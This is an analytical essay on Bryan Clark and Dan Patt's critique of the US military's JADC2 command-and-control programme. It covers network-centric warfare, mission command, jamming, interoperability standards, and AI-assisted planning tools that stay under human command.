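# Bryan Clark's critique of JADC2 and network-centric command and control

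## JADC2, network-centric warfare and Clark's work on them

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the US Department of Defense's effort to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services. Bryan Clark, a retired Navy submariner at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, has criticised it in print since 2020. His usual co-author is Dan Patt, a former official of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Clark and Patt accept that the services need to fight together better, but they argue that the Pentagon focuses on connecting forces and does too little to help commanders decide how to use them. They would let who commands whom depend on which communications survive an attack, and give junior commanders software that helps them assemble forces and plans.

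### Command and control in one kill chain

Command and control (C2) means deciding what forces should do, ordering it, and adjusting as events unfold. The abbreviation C3 adds communications.

Suppose an Air Force F-35 patrolling near a chain of islands detects an enemy missile launcher but has no weapon to spare for it. A Navy admiral on a ship two hundred miles away is running operations in the area, and the unit best placed to hit the launcher is an Army rocket battery on one of the islands. The aircraft's data must reach the admiral's staff in a format their computers can read. The staff then has to judge whether the launcher is real, whether friendly troops are nearby, and whether the battery should save its rockets for a more dangerous target. If the admiral approves the strike, the battery receives the order and coordinates and fires. Someone then has to check whether the strike worked.

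A kill chain is this sequence of sensing a target, deciding to act and striking it, together with the units that perform each step. Communications carry the data from aircraft to ship and the order from ship to battery. Command and control consists of the judgements made in between, which would still be needed even with a perfect radio link.

Parts of such a chain already exist. In *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), Sharp and Hacker (2023) cite a 2021 exercise in which an Army command system passed sensor data from an F-35 to artillery. Such links are hard to make routine because each service traditionally built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not interface with those of the Navy or the Air Force, according to Hoehn's (2021) Congressional Research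 Service report, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*. The pace of planning is another difficulty. Under joint doctrine, commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but defence officials expect future conflicts to leave them hours, minutes or possibly seconds.

Hoehn also distinguishes between two parts of "command and control", the authority to command and the technical means of exercising it. In the American system, the services organise, train and equip forces, and combatant commanders, such as the head of Indo-Pacific Command, employ them abroad. The distinction helps explain Clark's quarrel with the Pentagon, because a network can let the admiral reach the battery without settling who should command the battery once the link fails.

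### What JADC2 set out to do

JADC2 "aims to connect any sensor to any shooter", according to *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022), an article from the Pentagon's own news service. Officials liked to compare it with Uber. Uber's software finds the best match between riders and drivers based on distance, travel time and other factors, and JADC2 would match targets with weapons in much the same way. Hoehn, who reports the comparison, notes that Uber relies on cellular and Wi-Fi networks, which nobody is trying to jam.

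Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a classified JADC2 strategy in May 2021. The following March, the Department of Defense published an eight-page public version, the *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control Strategy* (2022). It organises the work around three functions. "Sense" means collecting and sharing data from every domain (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). "Make sense" means analysing that data, with artificial intelligence to speed up the work, to understand what the enemy is doing and may do next. "Act" means making decisions and sending them to the forces. Five lines of effort support these functions, covering data, people, technology, links to nuclear command, and information sharing with allies.

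This document already uses much of Clark's vocabulary. In it, the Department of Defense promised "planning and decision support applications" and required that forces be able to operate with minimum guidance when the enemy has degraded their communications. The criticism that JADC2 neglects command can therefore only be about emphasis. The text gives Clark some support there, because its most specific commitments concern data (minimum metadata tags, standard interfaces, common access practices), while its promises about decision-making are much more general. But the implementation plan, which probably contains the detailed tasks, is secret, and the eight public pages are weak evidence of where the effort went.

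The Pentagon described JADC2 as "an approach" that transcends any single system, which did not help the people who had to build it. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2022 that any two people would probably define JADC2 differently. A cross-functional team under the Joint Staff had been coordinating the work since January 2020, and in October 2022 the Office of the Secretary of Defense added an office to oversee acquisition and integration. Sharp and Hacker, who trace this history, estimated the research and development request for fiscal year 2024 at between $1.4 billion and $3.5 billion, depending on whether one counts a large Space Force technology programme. The Pentagon's own figure was $1.4 billion. These sums are modest for a plan to change how the whole force is commanded, and three quarters of the low estimate was for the individual services.

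Demarest (2023), in *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*, found that by August 2023 senior officers and officials were widely using the name CJADC2. The added C stands for "combined", the military word for operations with allies. Margie Palmieri, deputy head of the Pentagon's digital and AI office, told a conference that the department wanted to signal that it fights alongside allies "all the time". The Army and Air Force had already used the longer name in a two-year agreement in 2020. The change of name enlarged the task, because data now had to move between countries as well as between services.

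### The three service programmes

Most of the building happens inside the services, and each has a flagship effort.

The Air Force first intended its Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) to replace the E-3, an ageing aircraft that carries a large radar and a team of controllers. By 2023, as Sharp and Hacker describe, ABMS had become a much broader programme covering data processing, connectivity and applications. It was to rely on a planned Space Force constellation of hundreds of satellites in low orbit to carry command data around the world.

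Project Convergence, the Army's effort, is more a series of experiments than a product. Army Futures Command runs it and tests technologies in large annual exercises, including the one in which the F-35 data reached the artillery. British and Australian forces took part in 2022.

The Navy has said the least about Project Overmatch. The Chief of Naval Operations, the service's senior officer, assigned it to a rear admiral in October 2020. The project develops networks, data infrastructure and analytic tools so that ships and Marine units spread over a wide area can act together.

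*Pathways to Implementing Comprehensive and Collaborative JADC2*, a paper by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the three programmes as different approaches to the same aim, a targeting network that matches the right sensor to the right weapon. It says the approaches differ because the services have different capabilities. The risk for the imaginary battery on its island is that all three services could improve their own networks and still leave the admiral unable to use an Army rocket against a target that an Air Force jet has found.

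### Network-centric warfare and mission command

Clark reads JADC2 as a revival of network-centric warfare, the 1990s idea that linking forces in one network gives commanders shared awareness and so an advantage. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, set out the idea in *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. They argued that the strength of a modern force would come less from its individual ships and aircraft than from the network joining them.

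The advantage is supposed to arise in steps. Forces gather and exchange more information than the enemy can, which gives commanders at every level the same picture of the battle. The commanders can then act on it faster, which the theory's advocates call speed of command. Finally, units that are far apart can "self-synchronise", a term that *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* uses for forces organising themselves around an urgent task. In the island example, the battery and the admiral would both see the launcher on their screens, and the battery could coordinate directly with the F-35.

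The theory immediately drew critics, including T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, who replied in the same journal with *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He read Cebrowski and Garstka as predicting that whoever owned the network would have total dominance, and noted that they supported this prediction with studies of businesses.

Clark's own objection starts from a different reading of network-centric warfare. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) wrote that it set out to improve American decision-making "by centralizing it", and cited the 1998 article in support. Cebrowski described his idea in almost the opposite way. He told GCN (1998), a trade paper for government computing, that large military operations are best organised from the bottom up, that commanders tend to impose synchronisation from the top, and that network-centric warfare would let forces organise themselves.

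Clark's version is therefore unfair as a summary of what Cebrowski wanted. It makes more sense as a claim that headquarters start directing everybody once they can see and reach everybody. That claim is plausible whether or not the theory's founders wanted that result. It also matters for JADC2, because the Pentagon could sincerely intend to empower junior officers and still build a system that shifts decisions to their superiors.

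Clark draws on the older tradition of mission command, in which a senior commander gives subordinates the aim and leaves them to choose how to achieve it. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA) traces the practice to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. If the admiral has told the battery's commander that the whole operation is meant to keep a strait open for a convoy, and the radio then goes dead, the commander can still fire at a launcher that threatens the strait.

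The JADC2 strategy also includes mission command. The Department of Defense wants subordinates trained to act on a senior commander's intent "when communications linkages are broken" or when there is no time to ask. Before the Pentagon made any of the strategy public, Clark and Patt complained in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command* that the US military treated mission command as a fallback for units cut off from headquarters. They wanted it to be the normal way of commanding. A force that delegates only in emergencies will put its planning staffs and software at headquarters, so a battery commander who loses contact will be allowed to improvise but will have little staff or software support.

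### Clark, Patt and their sponsor

Clark served in Navy submarines as an enlisted sailor and then as an officer, according to his Hudson Institute biography, and was chief engineer and operations officer at the Navy's nuclear power training unit. He worked on the Navy headquarters staff from 2004 to 2011, retiring from uniformed service in 2008. He was also special assistant to the Chief of Naval Operations and ran the chief's Commander's Action Group, where he led work on Navy strategy and on operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, the contest over radio, radar and jamming. He was a senior fellow at CSBA from 2013 to 2019 and now directs Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. He was interested in what happens when radios stop working some years before JADC2 began.

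Patt had been deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technologies Office and advised the group that drafted the 2017 National Defense Strategy. When the 2020 study appeared, he was also chief executive of a commercial robotics and AI company. The study's third author, Harrison Schramm, is an operations researcher and former helicopter pilot.

DARPA paid for that study and had originated the concept it examined and recommended, Mosaic Warfare, in which commanders combine and recombine many small, specialised units with the help of machines. The authors thanked two DARPA officials and wrote that the work would not have been possible without their guidance. The wargames in the study, which are the main experimental support for Clark's position, therefore come from people with a stake in the result. Government sponsorship is ordinary at think tanks of this kind, and none of this makes the argument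 wrong.

### The main texts, in order

- 2020: Clark and colleagues publish *Mosaic Warfare* at CSBA and propose "decision-centric warfare", which seeks victory by deciding faster and better than the enemy while degrading the enemy's decisions.
- April 2020: Clark and Patt's *JADC2 Needs To Change Course*, in Breaking Defense, warns of a "Net-Centric Warfare 2.0".
- 14 January 2021: their *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, also in Breaking Defense, asks for tools that widen a commander's options.
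- Before March 2022: in RealClearDefense, Clark and Patt make the case for mission command as the default.
- December 2021: Clark alone writes *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* for a symposium of NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute.
- March 2022: Clark and Patt (2022), in *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*, condense their longer Hudson report "One-Size-Fits-None" for Breaking Defense.
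- Second half of 2023: Clark and Patt, in *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, tell RealClearDefense readers that the Pentagon is coming round.
- 23 September 2024: with Arun Seraphin and a colleague at the National Defense Industrial Association, an industry body, they publish *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*.

Hoehn cited the January 2021 article that August when he reported to Congress that some analysts doubted whether anyone could field a secure and reliable network under electronic attack.

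The focus of the criticism shifted over these four years. The early texts are about who should make decisions in battle. From 2022, Clark and Patt wrote more about who should decide what gets connected, and they wanted the Pentagon to start from field commanders' problems instead of universal standards. In 2023 they thought this was beginning to happen, and praised Congress and the Pentagon's new offices for it. A year later, they and their co-authors were again calling CJADC2 "increasingly nebulous", which they blamed on its treatment of joint integration as a communications problem.

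## Why Clark rejects connecting everything as the goal

Clark's argument has four premises, which he and his co-authors set out in separate texts between 2020 and 2022. First, enemy jamming will break links that span a whole theatre (the region in which a commander runs a campaign). Second, central control is brittle and predictable even while the links hold. Third, connecting more units creates more possible plans than a human staff can review. Fourth, universal standards, set from the top, take too long. A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, someone who expects heavy jamming might want universal standards even more, because such standards would give each unit more routes for its data.

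### Jamming and theatre-wide links

In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark and colleagues predicted that better Chinese and Russian electronic warfare would reduce American commanders' ability to see and communicate across a theatre. Distance is a large part of the problem because a jammer has to drown out the signal at the receiving antenna, where a transmission relayed by satellite from a distant headquarters is usually much weaker than one from a nearby ship.

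Lieutenant General Dennis Crall, who was in charge of JADC2 as the Joint Staff's director for command, control and communications, acknowledged in 2021 that the existing network was "too fragile to meet the demands of JADC2". The remark appears in *Probing the Fragility of JADC2*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. Mark Seip of MITRE, a federally funded research organisation, told AFCEA that the distances of the western Pacific leave little alternative to satellites. Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategy adviser, said China's forces have less reason to destroy satellites wholesale now that China's economy depends on them too. Jamming and hacking could still do much of the damage without leaving debris.

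Dougherty's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), also thought the Pentagon should give up its "obsession with regaining information dominance," which it called harmful because China and Russia are too capable to allow such dominance. All of this is expert forecasting, and none of it measures how much of a network would survive. Crall was also describing the current network, and its weaknesses are a reason to build a better one.

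Todd Harrison made the best case for connecting everything in *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, a 2021 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He argued that the gains from a battle network grow faster than the number of sensors, weapons and communication paths in it. In his hypothetical example, an enemy launches a hypersonic missile. An infrared satellite or an F-35 detects the launch, radar satellites follow the missile after its booster burns out, and the network passes the track to whichever aircraft, ship or ground battery can best intercept it. Meanwhile, other aircraft hunt the launcher. No local commander owns all those sensors, so a force that connected only neighbouring units could not do this.

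Harrison also argued that extra connections make a network less vulnerable, because data can take another path when the enemy cuts one. GPS needs 24 satellites for continuous global coverage, and the Space Force usually operates 30 to 32. He wanted battle networks to degrade gradually, as GPS does, by splitting into smaller subnetworks under attack and reconnecting when they can.

He gave no figures for the faster-than-proportional gains, but his point about spare paths is sound. It also leads back to Clark's argument, because a split network leaves groups of units that can communicate only among themselves, and someone has to command each group. Jamming is therefore a reason not to rely on continuous theatre-wide contact for command, but a much weaker reason not to build wide links and use them when they work. Clark and Patt accepted this in April 2020, writing in Breaking Defense that local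 commanders should align their efforts whenever theatre-wide communications were available.

Short links can also fail, which is a problem for Clark's alternative. Harrison's CSIS brief describes how Russian forces in Crimea in 2014 jammed the control links of Ukrainian drones and targeted Ukrainian troops whenever they used their radios.

### Why network-centric warfare failed

Clark and Patt wrote in Breaking Defense that the US military backed away from network-centric warfare when it became clear that the money and technology of the time could not provide the sensing and connections the concept required. They added another reason, that better visibility brings "new forms of uncertainty", and no budget would fix that. They took the phrase from H. R. McMaster, the Army general who later became national security adviser.

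The first reason is weaker than it looks because technology no longer has the same limits it had in the 1990s. Clark and Patt acknowledged that computing, AI and mobile communications had advanced, but thought that the confusion of war, together with Chinese and Russian jamming, could still reduce JADC2 to a modest improvement in connectivity.

In his CSIS brief, Harrison mostly blames management. The Pentagon relied on programmes such as the Army's Future Combat System and the Joint Tactical Radio System, which were meant to skip a generation of technology, and later cancelled or curtailed them. It gave responsibility for the whole effort to an office that had no control over the services' budgets. In 2003 it required every new radio to follow a common software architecture, including satellite radios whose data rates and frequencies the guidelines did not cover. It also defined the network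 so broadly that it included business computers as well as weapons.

According to Harrison, the Pentagon never finished the network, so nobody found out whether commanders would have fought better with it. If so, a well-run JADC2 might succeed where its predecessor failed. But his account supports Clark on one point, because the radio order is a clear case of a universal standard set before anyone knew how to apply it.

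### One decision-maker and false data

In *JADC2 Needs To Change Course*, the same April 2020 Breaking Defense article, Clark and Patt argued that even if the links hold, a centralised system still depends entirely on the perceptiveness, intentions and foresight of the person at its centre. The advice this person gets from software will sometimes be wrong, and far more often when an enemy withholds or manipulates the software's data. If one admiral directs every unit in the islands, a single false track on the admiral's screen can send all of them to the wrong place. An enemy would find it harder to fool five local commanders at once if they had their own sensors.

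Clark also objects that control from a distant headquarters makes forces more predictable. In their article on mission command, he and Patt wrote that such a headquarters gives up options early because it has to choose several steps ahead in case it loses contact. Commanders in the field can wait for newer information, and because they will not all make the same choices, the enemy has more to prepare for. Clark and Patt describe China's concept of "systems destruction warfare" as relying on American forces and tactics being predictable.

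Clark and Patt's evidence for the first complaint was the COVID-19 pandemic, which they called "a sort of natural experiment" in the Breaking Defense article. China first played down the outbreak, then locked down Hubei province on 23 January 2020 and reported no new local infections on 19 March. They suspected that poor decisions and suppressed information at the centre had caused many more deaths than China admitted. In the United States, businesses and local governments acted first. Unity of effort suffered, but they credited the American system with a burst of improvisation, including 15-minute tests, home tests and emergency ventilators.

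Clark and Patt's comparison of China and the United States shows very little. A natural experiment needs cases that are alike in most respects other than the one under study, and the two countries differ in almost everything that affects an epidemic. Clark and Patt also counted infections for China and inventions for the United States, so they never compared the two on the same outcome. Centralised China was doing well on infections, though they doubted its figures. They were writing within weeks of the first lockdown, so they were forecasting when they concluded that central control may win a battle but distributed forces are more likely to win the war.

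The case illustrates how the failure could happen. If the people at the centre have bad information, or reasons to ignore good information, everyone who depends on them goes wrong together. But one early episode cannot show how often this happens, or whether a dispersed system makes fewer mistakes or just different ones. The analogy is also imperfect, because the Chinese officials in Clark and Patt's story suppressed their own side's information, while the military premise concerns an enemy who falsifies it.

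The same pandemic also gives a reason to pool data. Harrison's CSIS brief describes BlueDot, an AI system that combines health reports, social media posts and airline ticketing data. It detected the outbreak in December 2019, before many health agencies knew of it, and passed its findings to human experts. Pooling the data did not require centralising authority. Clark and Patt offered a choice between sending data only to the centre and spreading tools through the ranks. A third arrangement could give everyone the same data and let local commanders decide, which is close to what Cebrowski said he wanted in the 1990s.

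Delegation may not make a force less predictable. Clark warned in his 2021 symposium paper that junior commanders who are cut off from headquarters and have no planning staff could fall back on habits the enemy knows. So the benefit he expects from mission command depends on helping those commanders plan.

### More plans than a staff can review

*The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* contains the premise most specific to Clark. He wrote that JADC2 should let commanders communicate with more varied forces, but that their staffs will be unable to review the growing range of courses of action (proposed plans that say which units do what, where and when) in time for them to be useful. Hurried staffs will then rely on doctrine and produce the same plans as before, despite the new connections.

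Suppose a commander has three sensors, two command posts and four weapons, and any of them can work with any other. That allows 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 kill chains. Doubling the number of each allows 6 × 4 × 8 = 192, eight times as many. The commander would also have to consider timing, routes and how the enemy might respond.

A staff needs only one good plan in time, and experienced officers can discard most of the 192 combinations at a glance. The arithmetic therefore supports the narrower claim that much of the value of a more varied force will go unused if planners consider only the combinations they already know. It does not prove that links are useless without planning tools. In Harrison's missile defence example, a faster link would help by itself.

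Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025) made a similar complaint from inside US European Command. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, they wrote that the Pentagon had modernised "control", the tools for directing action after a decision, but neglected command. They included JADC2 and all three service programmes in this criticism. They said a strike has to meet a handful of conditions, but committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious landing can involve hundreds that depend on one another. Ten months earlier, their own staff had been tracking such conditions by hand in PowerPoint.

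Quinn and his co-authors expect a war of attrition, something like the First World War with drones. Clark and Patt's January 2021 article in Breaking Defense instead argued that China would prefer to gain ground by steps short of war, against which a network for delivering strikes is of little use. Both groups found planning neglected despite these different forecasts, which strengthens the diagnosis. The same is not true of the remedy, because Quinn and his colleagues were promoting their own command's software, which serves a large regional headquarters, while Clark most wants to help junior commanders.

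Officials could fairly reply that they had always cared about decisions. Crall described JADC2 in January 2021 as a new decision-making approach, which Clark and Patt welcomed in Breaking Defense as "much-needed clarity". A few weeks later, Breaking Defense's *EXCLUSIVE JADC2 Strategy To Hit Milley's Desk In Days* (2021) described the forthcoming strategy similarly. The Sixteenth Air Force, the Air Force's information warfare command, suggested defining JADC2 by its ultimate purpose, "decision superiority". But in June, *DOD Looking for Advanced Command, Control Solution* (Vergun, 2021) gave the strategy's goal as linking networks and sensors to warfighters with shared data.

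As with the public strategy, the dispute is about emphasis. In 2024 Clark, Patt, Seraphin and their colleague argued that the services' programmes still centred on networking and left out logistics, the protection of forces and the development of courses of action. They plausibly suggested that this was because the Pentagon and its suppliers are organised around buying and managing programmes, which suits networking. They drew on a one-day symposium of government and industry leaders, followed by interviews and analysis. This evidence reasonably supports a judgement about priorities, but it does not include an audit of what the programmes spent or built.

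### Standards from the top

Clark and Patt argued against universal standards in *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities* in March 2022. They wrote that the US military has hundreds of networks and that synchronising them all is a vast undertaking. They argued that standards fixed in advance suited the landline telephone but will not give the flexibility that war demands. Most units first work with another service when they arrive in a regional commander's theatre, they added, so compatible radios would not by themselves make them a joint force. They expected universal interoperability to take decades, if it came at all.

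Their 5G example is odd. They said that even modern 5G networks need more flexibility than up-front universal standards allow, but 5G is itself an international standard, and phones work across borders because manufacturers and operators agreed on it. Their argument about old equipment is more persuasive. Air & Space Forces Magazine also judged that common standards alone were unlikely to solve the integration problem, and that retrofitting older systems could take years.

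Crall had already said much of this. AFCEA reported that at a March 2021 conference he called forcing all the services into one data standard "a fool's errand" and proposed a "federated" approach in which software translates between their formats. In remarks published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, he also complained that most things labelled interoperable do not work together, and that a change at one end forces a long list of changes elsewhere.

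A year later, Clark and Patt were attacking a position that Crall, the general in charge, had partly abandoned. The Joint Staff, however, was still writing requirements for everyone. Crall's deputy Stuart Whitehead told Breaking Defense in 2021 that JADC2 would work only if officials understood and documented requirements, particularly "at the enterprise level". Clark and Patt's criticism fits that process better than it fits Crall's views on data.

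### Starting from a commander's problem

They proposed reversing the order of work. In the island example from the previous section, Indo-Pacific Command might report that it cannot hit mobile launchers before they move. Engineers would then build only the links this kill chain needs between the F-35s, ships and rocket batteries already in the region, and test the chain with the crews who would use it. Then they would start on the next problem.

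*One-Size-Fits-None*, the longer report behind the article, divides up the labour. The Hudson Institute summarised it for newsletter readers on 19 March 2022. Its five recommendations are:

- Regional commands should identify their most pressing problems and work out "joint plays", ways for several services to tackle them together.
- The Joint Staff should abandon universal requirements and rank these problems across theatres, chiefly Europe and the Indo-Pacific.
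- The services should aim their experiments at the same problems, and check whether their existing force packages (the sets of units they put together for a task) help or hinder joint work.
- Defence agencies should receive money to develop the translation software and decision aids that all the services need.
- Pentagon leaders should support a pilot scheme that Congress had ordered for Indo-Pacific Command, and extend it to European Command.

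Clark and Patt explained that in the pilot, the command names the problems and the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office helps assemble government and commercial technology to solve them. The money matters because shared software easily ends up without a sponsor. Clark and Patt later called such tools "orphaned" because they don't belong to any of the offices that buy ships, aircraft and vehicles.

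Translating between systems on demand would make this quick. DARPA's STITCHES software, for example, automatically generates code that translates between two dissimilar systems, so neither has to be rebuilt around the other's format. The amount of work depends on how many systems must exchange data. Connecting 100 systems through one standard takes 100 conversions, while connecting each system directly to every other means translating between 4,950 pairs. Clark's method stays manageable if a few missions need only a few of those pairs, or if software can write the translators with little effort. Harrison cautions in his CSIS brief that each new connection still takes some preparation and development work.

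Clark and Patt used Ukraine as an example of the method. Ukrainian fighters had combined TB2 and Switchblade drones, Javelin anti-tank missiles, mobile phones and Starlink satellite terminals into working battle networks, without a ministry spending years writing requirements for them. Clark and Patt wrote this less than a month into the full-scale invasion and said it was too early for conclusions about the future of war. The example also supports their opponents, because the fighters could improvise only with common systems that others had already built. Starlink is a wide network that one company designed centrally, and mobile phones depend on universal standards.

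By 2024 the programme had become more general. Clark, Patt, Seraphin and their colleague gave six principles in *Integrated by Mission*:

1. Put federated integration, in which different systems keep their own designs, ahead of universal standards.
2. Concentrate on the data that systems exchange more than on the networks that carry it.
3. Build from replaceable modules, and delegate key decisions to the field.
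4. Create interoperability on demand, through translation tools and continuous software updates.
5. Organise the work around shared problems, such as a specific kill chain.
6. Recognise that organisation and culture are bigger obstacles than technology.

The sixth is hard to reconcile with a bottom-up method. If the services' habits are the main obstacle, someone above the services will have to overrule them. Three retired officers recognized this in a statement published by the Hudson Institute. They called JADC2 the key to deterring China and asked for a "Manhattan Project-like focus" on it. They wanted leaders to direct the money, the choice of problems and the command structures, and troops in the field to drive the concepts and the technical work. The three are very probably General Herbert "Hawk" Carlisle of the Air Force, Admiral Scott Swift of the Navy and Lieutenant General Eric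 Wesley of the Army, who joined Clark and Patt for the Hudson Institute's *Regaining Decision Advantage* (2022), an online discussion of JADC2. They shared Clark's method and were still eager for JADC2 to succeed.

### How much has to be common

Clark agrees that forces need interoperability, because his alternative requires units to combine and recombine. In a January 2021 Breaking Defense article, he and Patt asked for "sufficient communications and interoperability" to let them do so. The disagreement is over how much interoperability to build in advance, and for whom.

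Those who want more integration worry that local solutions will create new barriers. CNAS's *For JADC2 to Have a Chance, DoD Needs to Get Serious About Data Standards* (2021) reported that five big programmes took a third of all JADC2-related spending, and that the services were also developing their next generation of command systems separately. The CSIS paper on *Pathways* to JADC2 recommended a joint body to develop and manage an overall technical architecture, but it favoured building up from the services' own efforts rather than the single grand design that Clark opposes. One expert consulted for the paper cautioned that regional commands had not made interoperability a high priority, which is a serious problem for a plan that relies on those commands to lead. Harrison's CSIS brief adds that such commands tend to think about the next couple of years, which gets equipment out quickly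 but can neglect anything complex.

Uneven progress can also kill people. Sharp and Hacker recall that in 1994, over northern Iraq, Air Force F-15s shot down two Army helicopters whose older radios were incompatible with the jets' newer ones. In Afghanistan in 2014, a B-1 bomber's targeting pod could not detect the infrared beacons that marked American special forces, and another fatal friendly-fire incident followed. A programme that upgrades only the units in its chosen kill chains will make progress uneven by design. Some functions, especially identifying friendly forces, probably need a common minimum standard across all units, however long that takes. Sharp and Hacker do not conclude that the Pentagon should centralise further, warning that this could stifle experiments and turn the services against JADC2.

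Clark's own position also contains a tension. He wants commanders to have more possible combinations than the enemy can prepare for, but a handful of purpose-built kill chains provides only a few. In their 2024 paper, Clark, Patt, Seraphin and their colleague argue that the number would grow, because engineers could reuse the parts of one chain and add a single new component to serve another mission. That works only if the parts fit together in ways their first designers did not plan. The paper lets programme officials decide where the interfaces go, and if each office decides alone, the parts may not fit.

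## How context-centric command and AI-assisted planning would work

Clark would replace the fixed chain of command with context-centric C3, in which commanders control the forces they can communicate with. Armed forces usually decide first who should command whom, then ask engineers for a network that can carry the orders. In their 2020 study, Clark and colleagues suggested that this approach was partly why earlier military networks had failed, because a network that holds a chosen hierarchy together under attack may be impossible to build or afford.

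The study sets two conditions, in addition to a working radio link, for putting a unit under the nearest commander. Commanders should have no more units than they can manage, and tasks that depend on one another should stay with one commander, because two commanders who cannot talk may pursue conflicting priorities. Software would weigh these conditions against the state of the network and leave out units that are too hard to reach or unnecessary for the task. Clark and Patt named DARPA's DyNAMO as one piece of the technology. It is meant to connect units with different radios despite jamming.

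In a joint task force today, separate commanders run the air, land and sea forces under one overall commander. Under context-centric C3, each commander would lead a mix of forces from several services. In the island example, the captain of a destroyer could command the Army rocket battery because the destroyer is the only headquarters whose messages still reach the battery. Clark and colleagues left the necessary changes in doctrine for later work. These would be considerable, since the battery's officers would need to know in advance that they must obey a Navy captain they have never met.

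### From a task to an order

Clark and colleagues call their division of labour "human command and machine control". People choose the aims and accept the risks, and software works out which units could achieve the aims and how.

Suppose the destroyer's captain is in charge around the islands and wants the missile launcher destroyed. The captain enters a task order, which in the version built for the study's wargames included the task's nature, context, priority, timing, location and acceptable risk. The captain also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software lists the units in contact, and the captain decides which of them it may use, perhaps holding back the ship's own missiles in case of an air attack.

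The software then queries each available unit about what it could contribute, and the units "bid" for the task, much as drivers compete for a passenger in a ride-sharing service. The quality of a bid depends on factors such as distance, speed, mechanical condition and the likelihood of success. A drone close to the launcher would outbid a faster one on the far side of the islands. The software assembles a whole group of sensors, command posts and weapons, and simulates how it would perform. Pentagon officials also compared JADC2 with Uber, but they meant matching a target with a weapon.

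The software produces one or more courses of action, each specifying a force package, its tactics and its movements. The captain picks one or, if none suits, changes the task and runs the software again. In the wargames, commanders who rejected every plan could not write their own, a rule that kept them from returning to familiar tactics. A navy seems unlikely to accept that rule in combat, because a captain who already knew the right answer would have to keep adjusting the task until the software produced it.

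After the captain chooses, human staff send the orders, though the software might eventually do this. Units report when they finish, when they cannot finish, or when something the captain asked to hear about happens, such as a second launcher appearing. Every rerun takes time, and units can move out of reach or be destroyed while the captain is deciding. Clark and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because they expected the process to still be much quicker than planning by a staff.

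### What the AI decides

The study limits AI mainly to predicting how a proposed plan would turn out. A detailed physical simulation might take minutes when the captain has seconds, but a machine-learning model can compare the plan with earlier operations and predict the outcome in time. People still choose the aims, write the task orders and approve the plan. Clark and colleagues called a system that did all of this itself "general AI" and did not propose one.

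But some of the software's other work comes close to command. It divides the force among commanders, which determines who commands whom. It also selects which plans the captain sees. The wargame version offered three, and a captain cannot choose a plan the software leaves out.

The predictions will also vary in quality. Clark and colleagues noted that there is little data on electronic warfare against enemy air-defence radars, and that some of it may come from simulated radars, so they suggested methods that can learn from small samples. Such models will probably be least reliable for plans that nobody has tried, but Clark wanted the tools to look beyond doctrine and past engagements for such plans because they could surprise the enemy.

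### When jamming splits the force

Now suppose jamming cuts the admiral off from the islands and breaks the forces there into three groups. The software would turn each group into a cell under a commander who can reach its units. The units would need to have copies of the software with them already, since nobody could count on reaching a central computer. Within a cell, a unit needs a link to only one neighbour, which passes messages on to the rest.

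The cells would exchange data whenever a link returned. While out of contact, each would use its own sensors and a model of friendly behaviour to estimate what the others were doing, so that two cells did not, for example, fire at the same launcher. Clark and Patt expected headquarters to gather the local reports when contact resumed and to plan operations over longer periods.

Clark thinks ordinary mission command would fail here because junior commanders have no planning staff and would fall back on habit. The changing membership of the cells makes this worse. A Navy captain who has never directed rocket artillery may be given some and lose it an hour later. Clark and Patt thought field commanders would have trouble planning quickly when their forces change this often. That difficulty is a better argument for software than the number of possible plans, because experience helps an officer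 discard bad plans only when the units are familiar.

### Optionality and Mosaic Warfare

All this is meant to provide optionality, meaning the number and variety of workable courses of action open to a commander, now and later. In remarks reproduced in *Optionality* (2021), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, Clark said the most important thing was to have more options than the opponent. He contrasted this with planning by forecast, in which a commander chooses one course of action, gives it the resources it needs and sends the rest elsewhere, an approach that is efficient when the forecast is right.

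Keeping options open therefore has drawbacks. Clark's Hudson colleague Timothy Walton acknowledged in the briefing slides *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration* that it gives up efficiency and may produce less precise capabilities. The word "later" in the definition also matters. In a January 2021 Breaking Defense article, Clark asked for tools that would assess how each course of action affects future options. Firing the battery's last rockets at the launcher might be the best plan for the next hour but leave the convoy unprotected that evening.

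Clark named two sources of optionality, force design and command and control. For force design, he relied on Mosaic Warfare, DARPA's concept of combining and recombining many small, specialised units. A destroyer carries its own radar, command team and missiles, and is so expensive that the Navy can buy only a few and must protect each one. The study suggests that a frigate and several uncrewed vessels could replace three destroyers, or that one fighter directing drones and missiles could replace a pair of fighters.

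Such units can change roles during an operation. A small drone could switch between serving as a sensor, a decoy and a radio relay. Commanders could also risk it on a feint for which they would not risk a destroyer. If an enemy had built its defences around sinking aircraft carriers with ballistic missiles, the Americans could instead strike with drones and with missiles fired from submarines and uncrewed vessels. The Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* similarly proposes assembling forces shortly before they are used, so that the combination itself surprises the enemy.

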